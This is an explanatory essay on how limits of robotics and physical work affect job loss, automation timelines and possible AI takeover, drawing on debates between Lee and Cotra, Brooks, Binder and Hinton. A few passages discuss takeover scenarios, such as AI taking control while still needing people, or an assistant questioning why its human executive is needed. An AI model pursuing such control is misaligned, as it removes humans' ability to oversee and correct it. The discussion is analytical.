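# Automating office work and physical work: effects on job loss, AI takeover timelines and the jobs that might remain

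## What full automation and AI takeover mean here

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. For most of its history, that meant physical work such as digging ditches, weaving cloth and stamping metal. Since chatbots built on large language models (AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text) reached the public in late 2022, the fastest advances have been in office work. These systems now write software, draft legal documents and answer customers, while robots still fail at much of what tradespeople do easily. If AI takes the office jobs but cannot fix a pipe, how long would that delay full automation or an AI takeover?

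People who ask about full automation usually fear one of two outcomes. The first is that almost nobody will be able to earn a living. The second is AI takeover, which means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humanity survives. A shortage of capable robots might delay both outcomes or only one. To tell which, it helps to separate cognitive work from physical work. Cognitive work is anything a person can do entirely through a computer, which covers most white-collar work. Physical work, such as plumbing, nursing and mining, needs a person or a machine on site.

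### Three dates

Many authors use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer at under 4%, so the new numbers should also be treated as very uncertain.

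In a 2025 piece for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, with only about a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He extrapolated the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue and found that it would match the world's total pay for remote work in seven to eight years. He then assumed that growth would slow, as internet companies' revenue growth did after the dotcom boom.

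Near-total labour displacement is the state in which few people can earn a living by working. It is a separate event from AGI and could happen at a different time, since AGI would not by itself put plumbers out of work. It also differs from full automation, the point at which machines can do every task in production at least as well and as cheaply as people. Displacement could come after full automation if laws or customers' preferences keep people in their jobs. It could also come first: if the only jobs left were in plumbing and a few similar trades, there might be far too few of them, or they might pay too little, to support everyone who needed one.

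The date of a possible takeover depends instead on what AI systems can do, what people have put them in charge of, and whether they act against human wishes. A takeover does not require mass unemployment, and on both of the following accounts it could happen while most plumbers still had jobs. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI futures in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, uses "self-sufficient AI" for systems and machinery that could keep multiplying if every human died. She thinks AI could plausibly take control before reaching that point, while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly said in a June 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025) that an AI that took over "would need people for a while to run the power stations".

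The reverse order is also possible. In the same interview, Hinton imagined a company whose dim chief executive has a brilliant assistant. In the good version, the executive suggests things, the assistant makes them work, and everyone is happy. In the bad version, the assistant starts to wonder why the executive is needed. People have stopped doing useful work in both versions, but they have lost control only in the second.

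### Tasks, jobs and who gets replaced

A job consists of many tasks, and AI usually learns them one at a time. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer gave AI agents three pieces of the writer's own work: rebuilding an interactive web version of an economic model, writing a newsletter article from supplied data, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. In February 2026 the agents failed at all three. The writer put even odds on success by late 2027 for the web model, mid-2028 for the copying, and late 2028 or early 2029 for the article, but did not expect to be out of a job by then. For example, once AI writes better podcast questions than the staff do, the scarce skill will be asking a good follow-up during the recording. The writer concluded that people who forecast a job's end by reducing it to one task will usually pick too early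 a date.

METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, also covers tasks rather than whole jobs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the AI runs. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, averages their successful times, fits a curve of the AI's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The task lengths are based on people new to the project, such as freelancers, who are slower than experienced employees. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most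 jobs involve working with other people and have no agreed way to score the work.

There is also a gap between what machines can do and what they are used for. By early 2026 the best models matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI test built from realistic tasks in US occupations, but Epoch AI noted that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Part of the reason was that the test tasks were cleaner than real work, but reliability matters too. During the copying test, an agent's cursor stopped over the button that would have sent an article with garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. How long such gaps last will vary by industry. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles will delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Her reasons are that the industry is lightly regulated and keen to automate, so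 her argument does not extend to hospitals or building sites.

When a machine takes over a task, the worker may gain or lose. A machine complements a worker if it makes their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them if it replaces that labour. Hinton's niece answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes, but now a chatbot drafts the reply and she checks it, which takes five. The chatbot complements her because she can do the work of five people, but it substitutes for four other workers because the number of complaints has not grown. Hinton thinks medicine is different because patients would gladly take five times as much care if doctors became five times as productive.

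The number of workers needed is the amount people want multiplied by the labour each unit takes. When that labour falls to a fifth, employers need a fifth as many workers if demand stays the same, two fifths as many if it doubles, and just as many as before if it grows fivefold. Hinton thinks most jobs are more like answering complaints than like medicine.

### Moravec's paradox and the plumber

Computers beat people at chess long before robots could reliably clear a table. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out in the 1980s that adult feats of reasoning were easy to reproduce in machines, while a small child's ability to see and move was very hard. The usual explanation is that sight, balance and grip evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so brains are very good at them and people barely notice the effort. Arithmetic is recent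 and brains are bad at it, so machines can outperform people at it more easily.

Erdil argues that computers' speed advantage over people varies by task. He puts it at perhaps billions of times for arithmetic, about a thousand times for translation, and less than ten times for open-ended research on the web. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI moves on to tasks that people do well.

The paradox also turns up inside office work. Of the three tasks in the Epoch AI test, the copying was the dullest for a person, and the agents did very badly at it. The writer also cited a finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. That weakness soon stopped looking permanent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for a model released in November 2026, reports that the model scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1,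 a test of operating a computer. The paradox is reasonably good for predicting which tasks will be automated late, but not for identifying tasks that will never be automated.

Plumbing is a common example in this debate largely because of Hinton. On 28 June 2023, at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked him what careers young people should plan for, and Hinton answered "plumbing". *Existential risk of AI is 'not just science fiction': Hinton* (Hemmadi, 2023) covered the talk, and *Godfather of AI*, a blog post by marie for the conference organiser, gives his reasons. Hinton said that carpenters can no longer make a living from new furniture because machines make it, but they can still repair furniture and fit shelves into old houses where nothing is quite square.

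Variety protects plumbers from automation as much as manual skill does, because they have to work in each bathroom as it is, whereas a factory can arrange everything around the machine. Hinton repeated the advice in the 2025 podcast ("a good bet would be to be a plumber"), and news outlets such as NDTV reported it. His interviewer immediately added that it would hold until humanoid robots arrived, and Hinton has never presented plumbing as permanently safe. When someone at Collision asked whether there was anything a sufficiently well-trained model could not do, he said there was not, provided its training also covered vision and picking things up.

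### How much work has to happen in one place

The usual estimate of how much work is office work and how much is physical comes from the pandemic. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) used surveys of workers in almost 1,000 US occupations. It excluded any occupation that met at least one of fifteen conditions, such as workers spending most of the day on their feet, working outdoors daily, or rating the handling of objects as very important. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and 46% of wages. They included almost all computing jobs and 65% of office and administrative support jobs, but only 1% of installation, maintenance and repair jobs and 0% of construction jobs.

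About 54% of the US wage bill pays for work that has to be done in a particular place. Erdil put US wages for work that can be done from home at around $7.4 trillion a year, which leaves about $8.7 trillion for the rest. Physical work makes up a larger share in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman found that countries with less than a third of US income per head may have only half as large a share of jobs that can be done from home.

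These numbers are only a rough proxy for the split between cognitive and physical work, with errors in both directions. The 46% is on the high side. Dingel and Neiman call their 37% of jobs an upper bound because they ruled out only occupations with a clear obstacle to working from home. They counted 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and reversing that decision alone would cut the 37% by about six percentage points.

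Much place-bound work is not physical in the way plumbing is. The method classed any occupation that deals directly with the public as place-bound, though much of that work is conversation. It counted only 5% of jobs for doctors, nurses and other health practitioners as doable from home, even though diagnosis and record-keeping are largely cognitive. The method classifies whole occupations, so it cannot separate a nurse's paperwork from hands-on care. Place-bound work can also be automated, as the case of Hinton's furniture makers shows.

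A harder problem is that the 54% is based on 2018 wages, which AI could change. If AI made cognitive work nearly free, pay for physical work might rise because more projects would need it, or fall because millions of former office workers would compete for it. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warned against using their figures to estimate output, since the two kinds of job probably complement each other, as when architects need builders to carry out their designs. The 54% measures the share of wages paid for work that AI at a desk cannot do directly, but it doesn't show how long that work could support everyone else.

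### AI and office work in late 2026

AI's performance on tests of cognitive work improved very quickly during 2026. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for the previous version. Time horizons also grew quickly. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) measured about 50 minutes for the best model of March 2025, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's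 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models' judgement improved less. METR's staff asked models to design new AI tests and found none of the results useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline" and those of a year earlier clearly below the bar. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long at 80% reliability. The Remote Labor Index is some evidence against reading too much into that gap, since its projects are work that people paid for. But freelance projects are more clearly defined than most of an employee's work, and the best model still falls short on more than half of them.

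## The case that physical work will hold out for decades

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks AI will need people for decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gave less than a 10% chance that self-sufficient AI will exist within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never arrives at 10–20%. Cotra thought it was more likely than not to arrive within ten years.

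Lee's 50 years is a forecast of how long AI will depend on some people, and most people could lose their jobs well before then. Self-sufficient AI would have to run its own mines, power stations and chip factories without people, but it would not have to do other physical work such as home plumbing. Machines could put most plumbers out of work while a few specialists still kept the chip factories going. Lee's reasons are still relevant to jobs, because most of them concern how hard it is to build a robot that can replace a worker.

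### Hands and touch

Lee thinks dancing is fairly easy for robots because it is mostly physics. Picking something up without crushing it is much harder, and he thinks no humanoid on sale comes close to the human hand's combination of touch and fine control. He says he probably got some of this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has worked on robot hands since the 1970s.

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), points out that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use. A human hand also has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks illustrates their importance with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes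 a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she takes four times as long, fumbling repeatedly and failing to pick up a match that has fallen on the table.

Brooks mainly criticizes how companies train humanoid robots. In 2025 Tesla and Figure, two prominent makers, planned to rely on video of people doing everyday tasks, hoping that enough data would teach robots to use their hands as it had taught models to use language. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to prepare the data. Speech recognition software, for example, first splits sound into frequency bands, using methods that came from work on telephone networks, where engineers needed to know how much of a voice they could discard and still have the listener understand it. Engineers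 have no similar history of work on touch, and no standard way to record, store or play it back.

Video can't fill the gap, because two grips that look the same may apply very different force. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses that robots trained on human demonstrations are precise to within 1–3 centimetres. That is precise enough for folding towels, where a camera can also show whether the grip has worked, but it would not be enough for threading a pipe fitting behind a sink.

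The obvious reply is to collect touch data, and Brooks himself describes an MIT project that does this. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, and the robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements while its sensors record what it touches. A reader objected under the essay that the match experiment shows only that someone who learned with touch is clumsy without it, and that a machine might learn the same job from other sensors. Brooks answered that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras, which narrows his conclusion a lot. He still thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, since no laboratory has yet come close to demonstrating real dexterity. He also has a commercial interest, as his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids are coming.

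Other specialists agree that data matters but disagree about how much it can achieve. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), the speed of future progress depends partly on high-quality training data. A reporter who interviewed engineers inside and outside the humanoid robot companies told Science Friday that some expect more data, including touch data, to work for robots as it did for text, while others are very sceptical.

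Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than their bodies do, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. She is unsure about hands, and wants to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If someone could, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. If no one could, Lee and Brooks would have a much stronger case.

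### Falls, batteries and broken elbows

Balance is a safety problem as well as a technical one. Brooks explains that today's humanoids stay upright by using powerful motors to correct each wobble, so a robot that falls anyway may swing its metal legs very hard. Size makes this worse, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which would rule out most nursing and any repair with the customer in the room. A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories can fence the robots off, and that two years was a conservative estimate for when one could safely work outside its enclosure in an industrial setting. Fences would not help in a private house, but wheels might make the robots safer there, and Brooks expects many future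 humanoids to have them.

Lee puts even more weight on running costs. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. If the robot has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out, it will not pay for itself, however clever it is. Ľuboš Saloky, a professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, calls humanoids experimental because of their energy use, speed, cost and poor dexterity, though he sees almost unlimited potential once the technology matures.

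Robots do have the advantage of not needing sleep. A robot that worked around the clock at a third of human speed would do as much as a person on an eight-hour shift, less the time it spent charging. Longer hours make up for slowness but not for breakdowns. Cotra replies that very capable AI might invent small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, instead of building robots from motors and steel. Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AI would probably find some solution, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

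### From a prototype to a hundred million robots

Lee expects that once someone builds a humanoid with all the necessary abilities, it will take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee said that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it has started, but reliability is not.

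Their numbers are closer than they sound. Suppose makers build 10,000 humanoids this year, roughly Cotra's figure for current production, and double their output every year. If none wore out, there would be about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13, and a billion after nearly 17. That falls within Lee's range. Cotra gets an earlier date because she thinks the count of years may already have started and that millions of robots could be enough. Production could also grow faster, because a robot that did most manual work cheaply would face nearly unlimited demand, as *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) notes.

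Lee's evidence for slow growth is the company Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel at up to four miles an hour. About six years before the debate, he saw them at George Mason University in Virginia and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. He reported in *I ordered robot takeout on two campuses with wildly different results* (Full Stack Economics) that the company had 2,000 robots by 2022, up from 700 two years earlier, and that an executive had told him it could now afford to expand as fast as possible. In June 2026 Starship Technologies (2026) put its fleet at just over 3,000, so after nearly tripling in two years, the fleet grew by only about half in the next four.

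Starship also announced that it was leaving American campuses to concentrate on groceries and city deliveries. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) attributes the decision largely to student holidays, which left campus robots with about seven months of work a year. Starship's head of revenue compared 12 or 13 deliveries a day during those months with 15 a day all year round, or about twice as many deliveries per robot each year. A rival, Avride, took over 21 of the campuses. The Starship executive also warned that a new US rule restricting foreign-made robots might make the business unprofitable for everybody.

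This is good evidence that a useful robot can spread slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Before opening on a campus, Starship had to get permission, map the pavements, hire staff and sign up restaurants. Its technical problem was also easier than a robot plumber's would be. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* found that navigation is already in commercial use, while most industrial and household robot tasks are not. Lee expects driverless taxis to spread slowly too, even though Waymo's cars work. In a separate post, Brooks calls getting things to work at scale "orders of magnitude harder" than getting them to work at first.

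But by Starship's own figures, a robot saves only $3–4 on a grocery delivery compared with a courier. A machine that saved a full-time wage would give its owner much more reason to put up with permits and repairs. Lee's 2022 forecast also looks better than he now suggests. He expected robots on many more campuses within a couple of years, which happened, and wide use elsewhere to take a decade or two.

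### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, and much of that knowledge is hard to write down. He suspects other industries have the same problem.

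Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI will be better at working things out by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee wondered how large the profits would be if the factories ran no faster without their staff. Cotra replied that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, can easily supply, so the gain would come from building more factories. Lee agreed that people would push for this.

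His thought experiment is also harsher than what is likely to happen, because the experts would not all leave on the same day. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes AI directing human workers first, with fully autonomous factories coming later. During that first stage, AI systems could spend years watching and questioning the people who know how the machines behave.

Know-how may be harder to collect from the thousands of smaller suppliers further up the supply chain, where automating any one job earns less. When Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised this problem, Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do those jobs without special training for each. Fewer jobs may also need automating than it seems. Binder argues in *The AI industrial explosion part 5* that an economy built to make robots would need heavy-industry trades but no waiters, doctors or teachers.

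### The last few per cent of the job

Lee predicts that specialised machines will do 95–99% of a physical job and a person will do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the factory floor, unloading a self-driving lorry or repairing whatever breaks. A simple machine that does most of a task is usually cheaper and tougher than a humanoid that does all of it, so he expects people and robots to remain complements for a long time.

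That could still eliminate most jobs. As with the complaint letters that Hinton's niece answers, employers would need as many people as before only if output grew enough to make up for the automation. Output would have to grow twentyfold if machines did 95% of the labour, and a hundredfold if they did 99%. Lee expects production to grow, but his argument doesn't require nearly that much growth. AI could depend on human workers for 50 years even if each trade employed very few of them.

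Lee and Cotra disagree about how few people would be needed. Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough to support an AI civilisation with millions of robots. Lee thought this far too low because the leftover tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He first guessed tens of millions, but later said he didn't know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. He also conceded that AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively, though he hopes people would refuse.

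### What AI researchers predicted

A large survey seems to support an even longer delay. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. Both dates are for when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

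An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all occupations, and the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart, so the gap may not be the time robots will need to catch up. Some respondents may have thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. The questions also differed in other ways. The one about occupations came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Despite the instructions, some respondents may also have estimated when machines would be doing the work rather than when they would be able to.

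Other answers in the survey suggest that manual work was not the main reason. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. They also expected machines to be able to wire a new house sooner (in 17 years) than AI could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (in 22 years).

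The dates also depended heavily on how the survey asked for them. Respondents asked for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. The date for occupations had moved 48 years closer since the previous survey in 2022. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), that date was 122 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and finds that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

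The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey run in April and May, defined AGI as outperforming strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. That is later than the date given in 2023 for all tasks, including physical ones, so the choice of experts and the wording of the question seem to matter more than whether robots are involved. The panel may also have been too cautious about software. Its median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

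Many roboticists, who work more directly on the problem, agree with Lee. Nautilus' *Are humanoid robots the end of human work?* describes a debate at a conference in China on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority of the thousands of engineers there voted no before the debate began. But the question was only about humanoids, so someone who expected specialised machines and office software to take most jobs could also have voted no.

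Economists also expect most people to remain in the workforce. In a March 2026 survey covered in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the median economist expected that if AI progressed rapidly, 55% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. But the economists ranked assemblers and machine operators alongside clerical workers among the jobs with the worst prospects up to 2030, so they did not treat physical work as generally safe.

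### What would change Lee's mind

Lee would predict earlier dates if even mediocre humanoids quickly became common. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs. He will watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially how much they cost to buy and repair. If they start taking over a growing share of jobs, he can imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. If robotics improves quickly but makers build few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role.

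Cotra would also count specialised machines. She wants someone to work out how many people it takes to keep today's AI systems running, which she guesses is tens of millions, and track how fast that number falls.

Sales of humanoids could also be a misleading measure of progress. Brooks expects plenty of robots to be called humanoids within fifteen years, but he expects many of them to have wheels, one to three arms, and grippers or suction cups instead of fingers, with different designs for different jobs. Warehouses could fill with those machines without robots getting much closer to doing a plumber's work. A better sign of progress would be a robot that could move from one job to another without anyone rearranging the workplace for it.

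## The case that robots will follow soon after AI can do office work

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) suggests that robots may be clumsy mainly because no AI has been capable enough to control them. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also learn to operate machines. He thinks ordinary engineering could supply most of the machines, and that an economy devoted to building more of them would need less skilled manual work than people expect. If he is right, physical work would delay full automation by years rather than the decades Lee suggests.

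### An operator for the machines

People already do some physical work from a distance. They have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles, operated on patients through surgical robots and, since the late 1940s, handled radioactive material with mechanical arms. An AI as skilled as the human operators could take over the controls without anyone changing the machines.

Binder expects AGI to have that skill because some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require reasoning about space and predicting how objects will move. People can usually operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months, and even the hardest machines take at most several thousand hours to master. An AI with similar abilities should learn at least as quickly, and its owners could then copy what it learned to every other machine of that type.

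Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, which often cost several times as much as the arm. That was worthwhile only where a factory repeated the same movement very often. Hiring someone to operate a robot remotely was worthwhile only in places people couldn't go. There was little reason to build a general-purpose construction robot that would sit idle because nothing could control it, so Binder thinks the poor state of today's machines is weak evidence of what engineers could build.

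Artificial hands are a partial counterexample. They have always had a human brain to control them and an obvious market, yet some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable. Binder uses this example to show how much a good brain can do with a poor hand. It also suggests that a good hand is hard to make even when people want one, although a prosthesis has to be light and controlled by a human body, and a robot's hand does not.

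### How much of the work needs hands

To find out which jobs machines would have to take over, Binder imagined an economy that produces only robots, chips and whatever is needed to make more of them. He started from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and replaced the human workers with the equivalent robots and chips. Construction, machinery and electrical equipment dominated the resulting economy, and most services disappeared.

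He then broke the remaining occupations into work activities using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and weighted each activity by the number of people who do it. More than half of the labour either would not be needed or could be done by a remote worker, mostly as routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Another 6% was operating vehicles and machines such as cranes, where a person watches and works the controls. Inspection, such as reading an instrument or measuring a part, made up 8%, and Binder would use fixed sensors and a few cheap drones for it. The last 33% needed movement and manual dexterity.

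Half of that manual work takes place in factories, and 32% is field work, done outdoors in changing conditions. The other 18% is maintenance and repair, the work most like plumbing, which makes up only about 6% of all the labour this economy would need.

The number of workers in each occupation is measured, but Binder used his own judgement to sort their tasks into categories and to assess how easily machines could do them. He says the rigorous approach to construction would be to grade each task, from those machines have already done to the truly hard ones, and that he has not done this. Instead he argues that the remaining work on industrial sites, such as digging trenches, joining buried pipes and bolting hanging steel, is mostly coarse and heavy, so a machine could supply the force and would rarely need fine control.

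The count also leaves out household repairs, such as fixing a bathroom. It is therefore fairly good evidence that robots could multiply without anyone automating household plumbing, but weaker evidence about how long household plumbers will have work. A company with millions of capable robots would probably try to sell some to landlords, but a robot that can connect pipes in a new factory may still be useless in a hundred-year-old house.

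### A leak behind a cabinet

To fix a leaking joint behind a fitted cabinet, a robot first has to reach it. Buildings suit human bodies, so Binder expects a roughly human-shaped machine, perhaps with wheels or extra arms, to manage most of this work. The robot then has to find out what is wrong. Diagnosis is much of the reason repair is hard to automate today, but it is cognitive work, so Binder assumes that AGI could do it.

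Then the robot has to loosen the joint. A person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and Binder suggests that a robot could brace itself by clipping onto a fixture or clamping onto a heavy wheeled weight. He is much less confident about robots working by feel where no camera can see, because today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. He thinks automation may lag longest here.

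His other answer is to get rid of the task. A factory can build and test a whole unit before delivery, so the installer only has to put it in place. A repairer can swap out a faulty module and mend it on a bench elsewhere, as airlines and data centres already do. Designers can also put pipes and cables where a machine can reach them and use self-aligning fittings.

Redesign works best on things that nobody has built yet. Few owners would tear out a sound bathroom to make repairs easier for a robot, and most bathrooms that will need repairs in the next twenty years already exist. Binder accepts that some work on older equipment will stay manual for a while, that owners will scrap some of it, and that employing people may remain cheaper for the rest.

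Binder guesses that today's machines could not do "a few percent" of tasks, even if everything had to be automated. He lists working by feel without being able to see, the most dexterous handling, and routing floppy things such as cables. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires for a car's electrical system, but none can lay out the whole bundle from end to end. Machines could do a larger group of tasks only awkwardly in workplaces designed for human hands.

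Binder doubts that a few tasks that only people could do would hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. Binder thinks engineers will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. Lee predicts a similar split between machines and people but expects it to last for decades.

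### AI-directed workers before robots

People could also do the physical work while robots were still scarce. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the automation of physical production into three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical tasks following an AI system's instructions. In the second, robots replace those people in factories that build more robots. The third is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines do the building.

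Davidson and Hadshar expect physical automation to start later than cognitive automation and to go more slowly. An AI company can copy a finished model to thousands of computers almost at once, but robot makers have to build factories and then make each additional robot out of metal, motors and chips.

They think the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. That would take much more than moving office workers into manual jobs. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, if every American who could work from home switched to place-bound work, the place-bound workforce would grow by only about 60%, so each worker would have to produce about six times as much as now. That increase could be smaller if people also left shops and restaurants for factories and building sites, but it would still have to be large.

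Part of the gain could come from skill, since a novice guided by an expert through an earpiece might do in a day what would otherwise take months of training. More could come from better planning and from machines taking over part of each job. Binder notes that if automation cut the labour needed in construction to a tenth, today's workforce could build ten times as much. But the workers would also need far more materials and equipment. According to Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months to complete on average. At that speed, "a few years" is enough time for one or perhaps two rounds of large new factories. The tenfold figure is best read as a guess at what might be possible, since nobody has run a large workforce this way.

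If the first stage happens, it could be good for manual workers. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. AI would direct much of the work while still needing people to do it.

### Bad brains or bad bodies

Cotra, who also thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, bases her expectations on how AI learned office work. In her debate with Lee, she said that programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with a separate method for each. AI then learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, because companies trained models on a very broad range of material. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. Factory robots do one thing, and self-driving cars handle many situations but only drive. She expects general-purpose robots to come next.

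Her forecast depends less than Binder's on office skills carrying over to robots. It rests partly on companies already working on physical and cognitive automation in parallel. Robots could then improve through their own training even if an AI that excelled at office work turned out to be very bad at physical work such as plumbing.

Remote control helps separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its brain, because a human does the thinking. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) timed people using eye surgery instruments by hand and by remote control. By the fourth attempt, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by remote control, and the gap was still narrowing with practice. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people were fastest with their own hands on most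 of ten everyday tasks. Operators using the paper's own remote-control system took more than two and a half minutes to fold a towel, but succeeded 39 times out of 40.

These machines could therefore do the work, but slowly. Robots can make up for slowness by working longer hours, and some of the slowness may come from the controls rather than the body. But folding towels requires little strength, and neither experiment shows how often the machines would break down after a year of hard use.

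Part of the objection in Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* is that robot hands lack strength and durability. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg and the Shadow hand, advertised as the world's most advanced five-fingered hand, only 4 kg. Binder answers that a robot doesn't need to grip a wrench, because its makers can bolt the wrench to its arm. That would help with a stuck pipe joint, but a plumbing robot would have to change tools often.

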